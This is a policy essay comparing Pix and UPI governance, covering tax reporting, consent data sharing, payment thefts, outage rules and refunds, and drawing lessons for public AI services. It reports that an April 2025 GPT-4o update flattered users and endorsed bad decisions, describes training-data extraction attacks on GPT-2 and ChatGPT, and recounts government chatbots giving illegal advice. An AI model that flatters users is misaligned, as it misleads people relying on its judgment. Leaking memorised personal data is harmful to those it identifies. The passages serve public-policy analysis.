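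### What the tax authority may know

Brazil's most damaging dispute over payment data was about the reporting rule behind the false rumour of a Pix tax, not a leak. Banks had long sent the tax authority the monthly totals of customers who moved more than a certain amount. The secrecy law forbids these reports from including anything that identifies where the money came from or what the customer spent it on. The new rule, which took effect on 1 January 2025, extended this duty to payment companies and digital banks. It also raised the monthly reporting threshold from R$2,000 to R$5,000 for individuals and from R$6,000 to R$15,000 for businesses, so many people with modest incomes would have dropped out of the banks' reports.

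The rumour spread anyway. The most popular video, by the opposition congressman Nikolas Ferreira, received hundreds of millions of views. Ferreira conceded that the rule didn't tax Pix, but warned that the state would use it to watch informal workers. Denying the tax didn't address that warning, which was exaggerated but had some basis, since tax authorities collect such totals to compare them with declared income.

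On 15 January the government withdrew the rule. The next day it issued a temporary decree that treated Pix like cash, banned shops from charging extra for it and reaffirmed bank secrecy. Withdrawing the rule brought back the old thresholds, so banks again had to report people who moved R$2,000 a month. In August 2025, after a large police operation found that organised criminals had laundered money through payment companies, the tax authority put those companies under the same reporting duty as banks. This time the change survived. The government could now point to a criminal case, and it presented the rule as closing a loophole.

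India had a similar dispute that July. The state of Karnataka got data from payment companies on traders whose UPI receipts were above the threshold for sales tax registration, and sent notices to thousands of them. Some street vendors in Bengaluru took down their QR codes and asked for cash. The state then promised not to pursue small traders for old arrears.

Both governments had a legitimate purpose, since people who owe tax should pay it. But they had encouraged small traders to adopt digital payments because these were free and convenient, and many traders realised only later that they were also creating evidence that could be used to tax them. A government that plans to use a public system's records for tax would do better to publish the thresholds and exact data fields it will use before people depend on the system.

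### Sharing data with consent

Payment histories can also help the people whose payments they record. A vegetable seller with no credit record may get a loan if she can prove that customers pay her every day. Both countries have built systems that let her send that proof to a lender.

In Brazil's Open Finance, a loan applicant asks the lender to fetch her data, and her own bank checks that she agrees. The two institutions then exchange the data directly over standard connections. India puts a separate company, called an Account Aggregator, between the bank and the lender. The lender requests, for example, six months of statements to assess a loan. The applicant approves the request in the aggregator's app, which records the purpose, the period covered and how long the lender may keep the data. Her bank encrypts the statements, and the aggregator passes them on without being able to read them.

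About 112 million Indians had linked accounts to an aggregator by August 2025. Brazil had about 62 million active consents in Open Finance at the start of 2025, although one person can give several. India's system adds another company to pay, but gives users one place to review and cancel their permissions. Neither system solves the problem that someone who badly needs a loan will agree to almost anything, so limits on what lenders may ask for are at least as important as the consent screen.

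India is extending the idea beyond finance. Under a rule that took effect on 13 November 2026, companies can apply to become consent managers, which would let people control permissions for many kinds of service. Prokerala's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that applicants need a net worth of at least ₹20 million. The Data Protection Board has to assess applicants, so its lack of members is an immediate problem. Verma's *DPDP Dilemma* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether the board is ready.

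### A payment and a conversation, field by field

NPCI has already begun to combine payment records with conversations. In September 2026 its subsidiary added an assistant called MyUPI to BHIM, NPCI's own payment app, according to a Hindi press release on the Indian news site PressNote (2026). Customers can now describe a problem in their own words, which may include information that no payment form asks for.

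Suppose a woman pays a clinic ₹800 through UPI. That evening she asks a public AI assistant whether it is safe to take a bus to her sister's home in Pune. She tells it that she is eight weeks pregnant and that her husband doesn't know. The left-hand column below follows the RBI's list of what a payment record may include.

| Field | The payment | The conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, phone number, sometimes a tax or Aadhaar number | An account, if the service requires one; often clues in the text |
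| Other people | The clinic | Her husband and her sister, neither of whom has agreed to anything |
| Account details | Her account and the clinic's | None, unless she types them |
| Credentials | An encrypted PIN | None, unless she types them |
| Time | One timestamp | One for each message |
| Content | ₹800, and perhaps a short note | A pregnancy, a secret and a travel plan |
| Result | Success or failure | Advice that repeats much of what she wrote |

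Someone who read one evening of a woman's conversation with a state-run AI system could learn that she was pregnant and whom she was hiding it from, while a year of her payment records might only let them guess at the pregnancy.

The more practical difference is that NPCI can write a separate rule for each field of a payment. It can order apps to show only four digits of a phone number or forbid them to store a balance, and an auditor can check whether they obeyed. Such rules are harder to write for a conversation, because the sensitive part could be anywhere in it. Removing the woman's name would help, but her husband might still recognise her from the mention of the sister in Pune.

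### Which limits would still work

The first two purposes in NPCI's guideline, carrying out the customer's request and preventing fraud or abuse, suit an AI service. The third, anything else the operator specifies, would be dangerous because an AI operator will always want to use conversations to improve the model and can sincerely describe this as a benefit to users.

Payment companies also train software on their customers' records, usually to detect fraud. But a fraud model typically produces a score, while a language model produces text and can repeat what it learned. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce more than 600 passages from its training data, including one person's name, address and phone number. Two years later Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered over 10,000 such passages. Developers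 have since made extraction harder, but nobody can reliably find and remove one woman's sentence from a model's weights the way a bank can erase one customer's row from a database. If the operator has published the weights, it can't recall the copies either.

A storage rule like India's would not stop an AI company from retaining information by training a model on it. Suppose the government let a foreign company answer requests abroad as long as it deleted them within 24 hours. The company could train on the requests, delete them on time and still have some of the information in its model. A storage rule for AI would need a separate ban on training.

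Some public AI services have already faced parts of this problem. GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that the British government tested with up to 15,000 business users from November 2024, told users not to enter personal information. Its software checks each question for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, and prompts the user to rephrase if it finds one. The check is easy to run and catches common mistakes, but it would miss the pregnant woman's question, which contains no such pattern.

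The terms of Apertus, the Swiss open-weights model, deal with a different group, the people whose details were in the training data. The developers removed some kinds of personal data before training and used a method that makes the model less likely to memorise long passages. Anyone can still ask them to remove personal information. They add these requests to a filter that blocks the information in the model's answers, and they advise organisations running Apertus to download the latest filter every six months. The filter leaves the weights unchanged, so it protects people only where operators install it.

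Bhashini, India's translation service, runs a separate programme called Bhasha Daan ("language donation"), in which volunteers record and check sentences to help build its models. The programme supplies the text they read out, so they know what they are contributing and it is rarely private. Most people who use a translation service, such as someone translating a letter from a hospital, haven't volunteered to teach the model anything, and their text may be private. Keeping donation separate from ordinary use gives the operator less data, and probably less realistic data, but it is the fairest of the three arrangements. A public service should adopt it as a rule and let people who want to donate real conversations opt in.

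If a public gateway passes requests to commercial models, the supplier's terms matter too. In 2025 OpenAI didn't train on requests from business customers by default, but normally kept them for up to 30 days to check for misuse. That May, an American court hearing a copyright case ordered it to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stayed in force until September. A government can negotiate for no storage, which is safer than a promise to delete because a court can't make the supplier hand over data it never kept.

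The same reasoning applies to the government's own police and tax officials. Brazil's tax authority can do much of its work with monthly totals, but conversations can't be totalled that way, so officials would have to read the text. A public AI service should therefore release conversations only on a judge's order that identifies a person and a period, and should log every release. An independent body should hold the log, especially in India, where the IT ministry runs the services and the data-protection law lets the government exempt its own agencies. Even good rules can fail, as the Sisbajud leak showed, so the operator should delete most conversations within days. Deletion will leave less evidence when someone complains about a wrong answer, but letting users save a conversation for a complaint would reduce that problem.

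Published statistics carry over to AI more easily. NPCI's monthly figures let anyone check how dominant PhonePe is, and the BCB's figures for each municipality made Sarkisyan's study of small banks possible. An AI operator could publish the number of requests by language and application, the computing they used and the results of regular tests without anyone reading a conversation. Statistics on what people ask about are riskier, because software has to classify the text first, and a count of three questions about HIV from one village could identify someone. The operator should combine small groups or leave them out. It should also publish how many times officials asked for conversations and how often it refused.

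## How the rules change after launch

NPCI did not tell UPI apps to hide customers' phone numbers until 2026, ten years after launch. Nobody can foresee every such problem, so the operator of a public system needs a way to change its rules, and the firms that depend on it need some protection from sudden changes. The BCB amended the Pix regulation seven times in 2025, according to its slides for that December's Pix Forum meeting (Banco Central do Brasil, *Fórum Pix, 27ª Reunião Plenária*, 2025).

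| | Pix | UPI |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | BCB | NPCI, sometimes under pressure from the government |
| Whom it consults | The Pix Forum's working groups | The Steering Committee and working groups of members |
| What it publishes | Resolutions, manuals, timetables and slides | Abridged minutes and some of its circulars |
| Notice in recent cases | From none to 14 months | From almost none to ten weeks |
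| Who enforces the rule | BCB | NPCI, with the RBI behind it |
| Where a firm can appeal | The BCB itself, then the courts | The RBI and the courts |

### Who gets a say

The BCB's directors change the Pix rules by resolution, usually after their staff have consulted the Pix Forum. In August 2025 the directors gave the forum working groups on business models, technical standards and payment messages, along with a security group, as the law firm Demarest explains in *Central Bank of Brazil publishes rules enhancing Pix procedures* (2025). A new product can take years. The BCB first consulted the forum on automatic recurring payments in 2022, then consulted its working groups in 2023 and 2024, and launched the product in June 2025.

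In December 2025 the BCB answered each of twelve proposals from the forum's security group. It accepted two, accepted two in part, left two for later and rejected six, including a standard connection for contesting fraud flags. The slides give few reasons, but members can see what happened to each proposal.

Technical changes follow a more regular timetable. Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix, 28ª Reunião Plenária* (2026) shows that the BCB published a new version of its message catalogue on 27 March 2026, opened it for testing on 15 June and put it into use on 28 June. Banks therefore had three months to adapt their software.

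NPCI changes UPI's rules through numbered circulars to its members. The UPI Steering Committee endorses new features and sends the details to working groups. In January 2025, for example, the committee endorsed raising the payment limit to ₹500,000 and allowing payments from vehicles, according to NPCI's *Abridged Minutes of UPI Steering Committee Meeting held on 24th January 2025* (2025).

Outsiders can see much less of NPCI's rule changes than of the BCB's. Several entries in NPCI's public list of circulars consist of a number and the words "Please get in touch with your bank". An app can ask its sponsor bank for the text, but researchers and consumer groups have no sponsor bank. The RBI is more open about its own rules. It published its *Draft Master Directions on Cyber Resilience and Digital Payment Security Controls* for comment before issuing the final version, which requires payment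 operators to assess cyber risk before they launch a product or make a major change.

India handles appeals better than Brazil. Its payments law refers disputes between a participant and the operator to the RBI, so a bank that objects to NPCI's conduct can take its case outside NPCI. A Brazilian institution facing exclusion from Pix must first argue its case to the BCB, which wrote the rule and brought the case, before it can go to court. Indian courts can also hear challenges to UPI's rules. In November 2026, Punjabi Jagran reported that NPCI had told the Supreme Court that merchants couldn't pass the postponed fee on to customers.

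### Brazil tightens entry to Pix

At first, the BCB deliberately made it easy for unlicensed payment companies to join Pix, requiring only R$1 million in capital. Zetta's *Inovação e Inclusão Financeira* (2025) describes the BCB as having prudently encouraged new institutions in order to end Brazil's dependence on a few banks. Zetta's own members were among those that benefited.

By November 2024 the BCB thought that Pix had outgrown this approach. According to its review of 2023–2025, the system's success had attracted criminals and exposed weak procedures at some participants. The bank ruled that only institutions it had authorised could take part, and gave unauthorised companies already in Pix until the end of 2026 to apply. Every participant except credit cooperatives would also need at least R$5 million in capital from January 2026, which gave firms 14 months to raise the money.

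At the end of June 2025, criminals gained access to the systems of C&M Software, a technology company that connects smaller institutions to the BCB's network. An employee later told police that he had sold them his login for about R$15,000. The criminals used C&M's connection to send Pix orders in its clients' names. The BCB's settlement system checks that an order carries valid credentials and that the paying institution has enough money. These orders passed both checks, so the system moved the money within seconds. One client, BMP, lost R$541 million, and estimates of the total loss were around R$800 million. In late August, other thieves used a similar route through Sinqia.

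The criminals took money from the accounts that institutions keep at the BCB. Customers' balances were untouched, as the BCB emphasised at a press conference summarised in Brownpipe's *Resumo da coletiva de imprensa do BC sobre novas medidas de segurança*. On 5 September, a week after the Sinqia theft, the BCB announced emergency rules.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for unauthorised firms to apply | 31 December 2026 | 1 May 2026 |
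| Largest payment by an unauthorised firm, or by any institution that connects through a technology company | No special limit | R$15,000 |
| Wait before an expelled institution can reapply | 12 months | 60 months |
| Daily fine for ignoring the BCB's orders | None | R$10,000 to R$200,000 |

The R$15,000 limit took effect immediately. Stealing R$541 million under it would take more than 36,000 separate payments, which gives an alarm time to go off. Most shoppers wouldn't notice the limit, since 92 per cent of Pix payments from people to businesses in 2025 were under R$200. A company with a R$40,000 invoice would have to split it into three payments or use another bank.

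The daily fine depends on an institution's total assets and runs for up to 60 days, so the maximum total ranges from R$600,000 to R$12 million. It is meant to make a participant fix a problem after the BCB has told it to. Banco Central do Brasil's *BCB Resolution No. 559 of April 23, 2026* (2026) gave the BCB the power to demand a report from an independent auditor. Firms that miss the deadline to apply for authorisation now lose their place in Pix.

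The BCB's list of 2025 consultations includes none on these entry rules. That is understandable, because with advance notice of a payment limit, thieves would have known how long they had before it took effect. Strickland and Lula (2025) report that Isaac Sidney, president of the Brazilian bank federation, called the measures exceptional but indispensable. Most large banks have their own connections to the BCB, so the limit affected them little.

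Stricter entry rules for small payment companies wouldn't have stopped the thefts. BMP already had the BCB's authorisation, and the victims of the Sinqia theft included HSBC. The weak point was the technology companies. Another of the September rules requires them to get the BCB's accreditation and prove their technical and operational capacity, according to Machado Meyer's *BCB new rules to increase the cybersecurity of the SFN and SPB*. IEPE/CdG (2025), a Brazilian economic research institute, interprets the package as the start of bringing every firm in the expanded financial system back under the BCB's supervision. The thefts seem to have sped up a change that the BCB already wanted.

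### Who paid for the light start

Easy entry helped Pix grow and helped small institutions compete with the big banks. Institutions that lost reserves to thieves bore the first large cost of weak supervision, and later costs fell on firms that had done nothing wrong.

An institution that connects through a technology company stays under the R$15,000 limit until the BCB accredits that company. The BCB later extended the technology companies' deadline to adapt from four months to eight, according to SB24Horas. The extension helps those companies, but their clients may stay under the limit for longer because of a delay they can't control.

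The September rules also restricted who could sponsor an unauthorised firm. By December, 70 unauthorised firms remained, and 31 of them needed a new sponsor. Those 31 had until 3 March 2026 to find one, or the BCB would expel them the next day.

Strict entry rules from 2020 would have avoided some of this, but they would probably have made Pix slower to spread and more dependent on the large banks. It would have been a better compromise for the BCB to let small firms and their suppliers in quickly, cap what they could send from the start, and raise the cap once it had inspected them. It adopted something similar only after criminals had stolen well over a billion reais.

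### The instalment rules that never came

The BCB can also decide not to make a rule. Many Brazilian banks let customers pay a shop through Pix and repay the bank in instalments, usually with interest. The shop gets the full price at once. Each bank sets its own terms and designs its own screens.

The BCB planned a standard version, Pix Parcelado, to make these offers easier to compare. It promised rules for September 2025, then postponed them to the end of October, as Payment Expert's *Brazil’s race to standardise Pix Parcelado for further instant payment growth* (2025) reports. On 4 December it told the Pix Forum that it had given up on regulating the product, according to O Popular's *Banco Central desiste de regulamentar Pix parcelado*. The slides for the same meeting still described the product as "in discussion".

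The BCB did forbid banks from using the name Pix Parcelado. Idec, a consumer group that attended the meeting, called the ban cosmetic and the whole decision "unacceptable", according to Itabira Online. Idec expects borrowers to face a confusing range of loans without minimum standards of transparency, and some to take on more debt than they can repay.

Idec's complaint about transparency is persuasive. Brazil's general consumer and credit laws still apply to these loans, but a customer at the till will struggle to compare two banks that present their costs differently. The BCB may have had doubts about standardising loans in the same way as payments, because a loan's price depends on the borrower. Idec had little it could do, since it is much harder to appeal against the absence of a rule than against a fine. Shops and borrowers therefore depend on the forum more than banks do, although the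 forum can only advise.

### India limits the requests that overloaded UPI

UPI's troubles in 2025 began with banks sending too many status checks. A bank can send NPCI a status check when it doesn't hear whether a payment succeeded. If NPCI is slow to answer, the bank may send another, which slows NPCI further. If 10,000 payments were waiting and banks checked each one every five seconds, NPCI would get 180,000 extra requests in 90 seconds.

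UPI failed for five hours on 12 April 2025, its longest outage in more than three years, according to Free Press Journal's *UPI Status Check Rules Tightened, NPCI Moves To Prevent Repeat Outages* (2025). It had already failed on 26 March and 2 April. Customers couldn't pay, and shops without another way to accept money lost sales.

On 26 April NPCI issued a circular requiring banks to wait 90 seconds before the first status check on a payment and to send at most three checks within two hours. Upstox's *Banks told to audit UPI systems, follow new API usage norms* (2025) reports that NPCI also ordered immediate audits by outside security firms. Two days after the circular, the finance minister told NPCI to make UPI more robust.

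Another circular, on 21 May, covered ten common types of request. Customers can now check their balance no more than 50 times a day in each app, and apps must restrict automatic requests during the busiest hours. Banks had about ten weeks, until 31 July, to comply. Those that didn't could face penalties, limits on their requests or a ban on signing up customers, according to a news report reposted by caalley, a website for Indian accountants. NPCI doesn't always carry out such threats, and has repeatedly deferred the market-share cap.

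Reports differ on whether banks had broken a rule. Outlook Money's *NPCI tightens UPI API rules from August 1 after repeated outages* cites an internal NPCI finding that some banks had ignored an existing limit of three checks, 90 seconds apart. But a source quoted by Kawale and Panda (2025), in *NPCI Issues 2 Circulars on API Usage*, said at the time "there was no limit to how many times a bank could send queries". Both could be right if NPCI had a written limit that its software didn't enforce. A complete public archive of circulars would help settle the question.

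If that is what happened, a clearer circular would solve only part of the problem. NPCI could also make its switch reject any check sent too early, which would work whether or not banks were careful. It said in April that it might add such automatic limits after consulting the Steering Committee. The committee next met on 27 June, when NPCI briefed members on the circulars it had issued since January, according to NPCI's *Abridged Minutes of UPI Steering Committee Meeting held on 27th June 2025* (2025). The full committee therefore discussed the outage rules two months after NPCI issued the first of them.

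NPCI and the BCB were right to act before holding a long consultation. But an operator should explain an emergency rule publicly and let it lapse on a set date unless it can justify keeping it. The BCB published its rules in full, while much of what the public knows about NPCI's rules comes from the press.

### What a test can prove about a model

NPCI can test its 90-second rule almost completely. Engineers send a status check after 89 seconds and confirm that the switch rejects it, then send another after 90 seconds and confirm that the switch answers it. If the software is working, the result will be the same for every bank and every payment.

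A public AI operator can't test a new model this way, because it can try only a tiny fraction of what people might ask. If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of requests, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still pass 5 per cent of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a harmful answer, the operator can be fairly confident only that the rate of harmful answers is below 3 in 1,000. For a service with a million requests a day, that could mean up to 3,000 harmful answers daily. To lower that limit to ten a day, the operator would need 300,000 tests without a failure, and someone would have to judge every answer.

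Even this assumes that the test questions resemble real ones. OpenAI learned how much that matters in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was wrong, but the company released it anyway. The model flattered people and endorsed bad decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release and admitted that its release tests hadn't measured flattery. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, and the user trial was bound to miss the problem because it measured what users liked, and they liked being flattered.

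The British government was more cautious with GOV.UK Chat. It tried an early version with about 1,000 people in late 2023 and published the results in January 2024. Nearly 70 per cent found the answers useful, but the team judged them too inaccurate for an official website. It revised the chatbot and tested it with a larger group instead of opening it to everyone. Waiting was easy because nobody depended on the service yet. Once millions of people use a public model, delaying an update also leaves them with the old model's mistakes.

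### Releasing an update in stages

The operator can limit the damage by giving the new model only 1 per cent of requests at first. In the example above, a fault that would have caused 3,000 harmful answers a day would then cause 30. Someone still has to look for them, and a random sample may miss small groups. If one request in 10,000 is in a particular language, a 1 per cent trial on a service with a million requests a day would include about one request a day in that language. The operator should therefore send the new model a larger share of the requests in less common languages, and have people check those answers before users see them.

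The BCB's timetable for introducing its new system to recover stolen money is a good template for the remaining steps. The BCB published the rules in August 2025, made the system optional on 26 November and compulsory on 2 February 2026, and kept the old connection open until 10 May. A public AI operator could publish a new model's test results, let departments opt in, make it the default a few months later and then retire the old model. This costs more because the operator needs enough chips to run both models.

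Departments also need to know which version of a model they are using. The name of the Swiss public model Apertus-70B-2509 includes its release month, September 2025. The operator of a shared model should give a new version number to any change that could affect answers, including changes to hidden instructions and safety filters. Otherwise a department might spend weeks searching its own software for a problem that the change caused.

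Commercial providers are inconsistent about how much notice they give before withdrawing a model. OpenAI gave three months' notice when it retired GPT-4.5 from its developer service in 2025. That August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers after complaints. A public service should treat developers and chatbot users more alike. Three months is a reasonable minimum for a ministry that has to compare two models and rewrite its instructions for the new one, and an application that helps to decide benefit claims may need longer.

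Emergencies need a different rule, one that restricts a service without shutting it down. The R$15,000 limit reduced what thieves could take without cutting small institutions off from Pix. An AI operator that found a serious fault could let a model keep answering simple questions but stop it from sending messages or changing records. The same approach would suit new applications. A homework helper could start within days under a limit on requests, while an application that handles benefit claims would have to pass an independent audit first.

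### Withdrawing a model that people have downloaded

When an update made OpenAI's model flatter users, the company could withdraw it within days because it ran the model itself and had kept the previous version. If OpenAI had published the updated model's weights, anyone with a copy could have kept using them.

Licences offer limited control. BLOOM, a multilingual model trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, has a licence that forbids certain harmful uses and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A court might enforce these terms against a known company, but they would hardly deter an anonymous fraudster. Apertus's filter for personal data has the same weakness because it is optional.

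A government has more power over its own departments. An April 2025 White House memorandum requires US agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it and to stop using it if it doesn't meet minimum standards. Because the duty falls on the agency using the AI, it would also apply to a downloaded model. The developer can also withdraw permission to use the model's name, much as the BCB did with Pix Parcelado. A company would then be unable to advertise a faulty copy as the national model, though anyone could still run one.

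Since none of this can recall published weights, publishing them should require stronger evidence than offering a model through a website. A public developer could run the model itself for several months, fix the faults users find, and then publish the weights. The delay would inconvenience hospitals that want to keep their data on site, and it would achieve little if people could already download a more capable model with the same dangers. The developer should therefore test whether its model would give people dangerous abilities they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and delay longest when it would.

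## Who answers when something goes wrong

Some faults get through even a careful release, and the people they harm need somebody to put things right. Suppose a customer pays R$1,000 through Pix for a phone. If the money leaves her account but never reaches the shop, the system has failed. If it reaches a fake shop that never sends the phone, the system has carried out her instructions, but a fraudster has tricked her. Suppose instead that she asks a public chatbot whether she can return a phone, and it wrongly answers that she can't. She may never learn that the answer was wrong, because nothing crashed and nobody cheated her.

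### How Brazil gets money back

Since 2021, Pix has had a special return mechanism (MED, from its Portuguese name) for fraud and for operational failures. Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025) sets out the original procedure for fraud, which started with a complaint to the victim's bank:

1. The victim contests the payment. Since October 2025, banks have had to let customers do this in the app. IstoÉ's *Caiu em golpe do Pix?* (2026) gives the time limit as 80 days from the payment.
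2. Her bank notifies the bank that received the money, which blocks what is left in the account, up to the contested amount.
3. The receiving bank has up to seven days to decide whether there was fraud.
4. If it accepts the complaint, her bank has 72 hours to request a return. The receiving bank sends back what it can, and the account holder gets a fraud flag in the key directory.

A receiving bank can also act before anyone complains, by blocking a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours while it investigates.

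According to Itabira Online, the mechanism doesn't cover commercial disputes or a payer's own mistakes, such as a mistyped key. If an honest seller sends the wrong phone, the customer has to resolve the problem with the seller.

In 2025 the mechanism recovered an average of only 9.3 per cent of the money that customers contested. Banco Central do Brasil says this was because banks could block money only in the first account that received it, and thieves quickly moved it to others, often accounts that their holders had lent or sold.

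### Following the money further

The 2026 extension, MED 2.0, lets the key directory trace money through later accounts. An algorithm picks the transfers most likely to have carried the money, and the directory notifies all the banks involved. Each bank blocks what money it can and reviews its own customer.

Banco Central do Brasil illustrates this with a victim who loses R$1,000. The fraudster's account is empty by the time the notice arrives. The directory then requests money from the later accounts one by one. One contains R$200, the next is empty and another has R$50. The last has R$800, and the bank returns the R$750 the victim is still owed. Most victims will recover less, since thieves can also withdraw cash or buy things.

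The money can be returned only along an unbroken chain of transfers that the banks have confirmed as fraudulent. If a thief buys a television from an honest shop, the shop's bank should reject the notice, and the shop keeps its money. Accounts further down the chain don't have to return money either, but one can still be flagged for fraud if its own bank accepts the notice.

The new system became compulsory in February 2026, but it traced money only to the first account until 11 May, according to the timetable that Banco Central do Brasil (BCB) showed the Pix Forum. News reports often date the deeper tracing from February, and Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0 de valores* (2026) reports that the BCB had to clarify this in August. The 9.3 per cent is therefore a baseline for judging the extension. Experts cited by Itabira Online expected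 the new rules to cut successful scams by up to 40 per cent, but they made that forecast before the deeper tracing began.

Making returns easier also helps dishonest customers. A buyer can collect a phone, falsely report the payment as fraud and get the money back, so the shop loses both the phone and the money. Shops can contest such a return, and the BCB recently extended their deadline from 30 days to 80, the same as for buyers' complaints, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix que pode ajudar a inibir* (2026).

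Brazil's banks still lack a common standard for deciding what looks like fraud. The BCB had planned to define minimum criteria in the second half of 2026, but *Banco Central anuncia novas funcionalidades e medidas de segurança para o Pix* (Domingues, 2026) lists objective criteria for rejecting payments and blocking money among the plans for 2027. Until then, two banks can reach different decisions on the same evidence. The BCB also plans a tool for returning money sent by mistake, which would fill one of the mechanism's gaps.

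The BCB also plans to start using machine learning in 2027 to calculate the probability of fraud for every Pix payment in real time, and to share the result with banks. The banks will still decide whether to reject a payment. But if a bank rejects payments to an honest shopkeeper because of a bad score, the BCB will face a problem familiar from AI, because the shopkeeper will reasonably want an explanation from it as well as from the bank.

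The low recovery rate doesn't seem to have damaged Pix's reputation. *Inclusão e cidadania financeira* (Galípolo, 2026), a presentation by the BCB's president, cites a survey in which 80 per cent of Brazilians trusted Pix, more than the 70 per cent who trusted their spouse.

### India pays for delays

India's rules are most generous to customers when the system itself fails. Since 2019 the RBI has required banks to reverse a failed UPI payment automatically, within one day for a transfer between people and five days for a payment to a shop. After that the customer is due ₹100 a day without having to ask. If a ₹200 payment never reaches the grocer and the bank takes 15 days to return it, the customer should get an extra ₹1,000. That gives banks a strong reason to fix even tiny failures.

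Separate rules from 2017 cover payments that a customer didn't authorise. She loses nothing if the bank was at fault, or if neither was at fault and she reports the payment within three working days. The bank has to prove that she was liable.

A customer who typed her own PIN because a fraudster lied to her has much less protection. She can call a national helpline, 1930, through which police and banks try to freeze the money. In February 2026 the RBI proposed paying victims of small frauds up to ₹25,000 in compensation. This would help people whose money is already gone and can't be recovered by tracing it.

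A customer with an ordinary complaint starts with the app and can then go to its sponsor bank, her own bank and NPCI. If her bank hasn't resolved it within 30 days, she can take it to the RBI's ombudsman for free. A new ombudsman scheme that took effect in July 2026 raised the limit on compensation for resulting losses from ₹2 million to ₹3 million.

Britain has gone further. Since October 2024, it has made banks reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000. The refund doesn't depend on how quickly the thief spent the money, and because the sending and receiving banks split the cost, both have a reason to prevent fraud. But customers may take less care, and banks may delay legitimate payments more often.

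### What a refund needs

All these rules rely on a record of what happened, a known recipient and some agreement on what counts as an error. Fraudulent payments meet these conditions less well than failed payments do, and a model's answers may meet none of them.

| | Failed payment | Payment to a fraudster | Wrong answer from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Banks and the operator have one | Banks and the operator have one | Only if someone saved the conversation and the model version |
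| Recipient | A known account | A known account, then others that are harder to trace | Often nobody has gained anything that could be returned |
| Test of error | Did the money arrive? | A bank weighs the evidence | Easy for a tax deadline, hard for advice, sometimes impossible for politics |

The most important difference from payment fraud is that no one receives the money a person loses through a chatbot's mistake. If a woman misses a benefit deadline because of a chatbot's answer, there is no recipient's account to block. Someone who didn't take her money has to compensate her, so a public AI service needs a rule in advance on who will pay.

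### Two public chatbots that gave wrong answers

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. It used Microsoft's AI services and drew on the city's web pages. In March 2024 The Markup, an American news outlet that investigates technology, published a test of it with two local newsrooms.

The reporters asked questions that a landlord or shopkeeper might ask. According to the chatbot, landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. All three practices were illegal in New York. To check whether the voucher answer was a one-off, ten Markup staff members asked the same question, and all of them got the wrong answer.

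The city left the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong but argued that new technology has to be tried in the real world. The city strengthened its warnings and told users not to treat the answers as legal advice. Days after the investigation, the Associated Press got more bad answers from the chatbot, including that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

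Adams had a point about real-world testing, but Britain had tested GOV.UK Chat with a limited group and delayed the public launch. New York's warning also undermined the service. A shopkeeper who has to check every answer with a lawyer gains very little, and shopkeepers who can't afford a lawyer are the most likely to rely on the chatbot. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said he would shut it down.

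Canada's national tax agency launched its chatbot, Charlie, in 2020, before the current kind of AI chatbot became common. In October 2025 the country's auditor general reported that Charlie had answered only two of six test questions correctly. Six questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but they were enough to show a problem that the agency should have found itself.

The auditors also phoned the agency's call centres, where staff answered general questions about personal tax correctly only 17 per cent of the time. The two tests used different questions, so they don't prove that Charlie was better than the staff, but a government deciding whether a chatbot is accurate enough shouldn't assume that its human advice is good. The agency has since released a test version based on generative AI, and reports better results from its own tests. An outside auditor should repeat the exercise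 with several hundred questions.

### Who pays for a wrong answer?

Suppose a café owner in New York believed the chatbot and kept some of her waiters' tips. The waiters could recover the tips from her, and perhaps an equal amount in damages. She might ask the city to compensate her, but the city would point to its warning and argue that she should have checked the law. Microsoft's contract was with the city, not her. So the loss would probably fall on the user, who was least able to prevent the mistake.

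Air Canada, a private company, found it harder to escape liability. In 2022 its chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled against it and awarded the customer about C$650. The tribunal rejected what it understood to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It saw no reason why the customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

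The same reasoning won't always work against a government. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired welder lost six months of disability benefits after following an official's outdated advice about how much he could earn. The US Supreme Court held that the advice didn't entitle him to money that the law denied him. The rule makes sense, because otherwise a careless clerk could in effect rewrite a statute, but it leaves the citizen bearing the cost of the government's mistake. German law offers more protection, since public bodies can owe damages when an official negligently gives false information. Canadian taxpayers still owe the correct tax after bad advice from the tax agency, but they can ask it to cancel penalties and interest.

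Suing the model's maker is unlikely to help much either. The European Union's new product liability rules, which include AI and other software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not a fine or a missed benefit. They also exempt free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The two Swiss universities that developed Apertus protect themselves further by asking users, in the model's terms, to cover any claims that third parties bring against the universities. That is understandable, since researchers who publish a model can't see how people use it, but a ministry that builds a service on Apertus must therefore expect to answer for the service itself.

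The department that offers the service should compensate the public, so that citizens don't have to work out who caused an error before they can complain. The department chose the task, it can check answers against its own rules, and users know its name. It can then recover the money by contract. For example, the operator should pay if it changed the model without notice, and the maker should pay if it hid a known fault.

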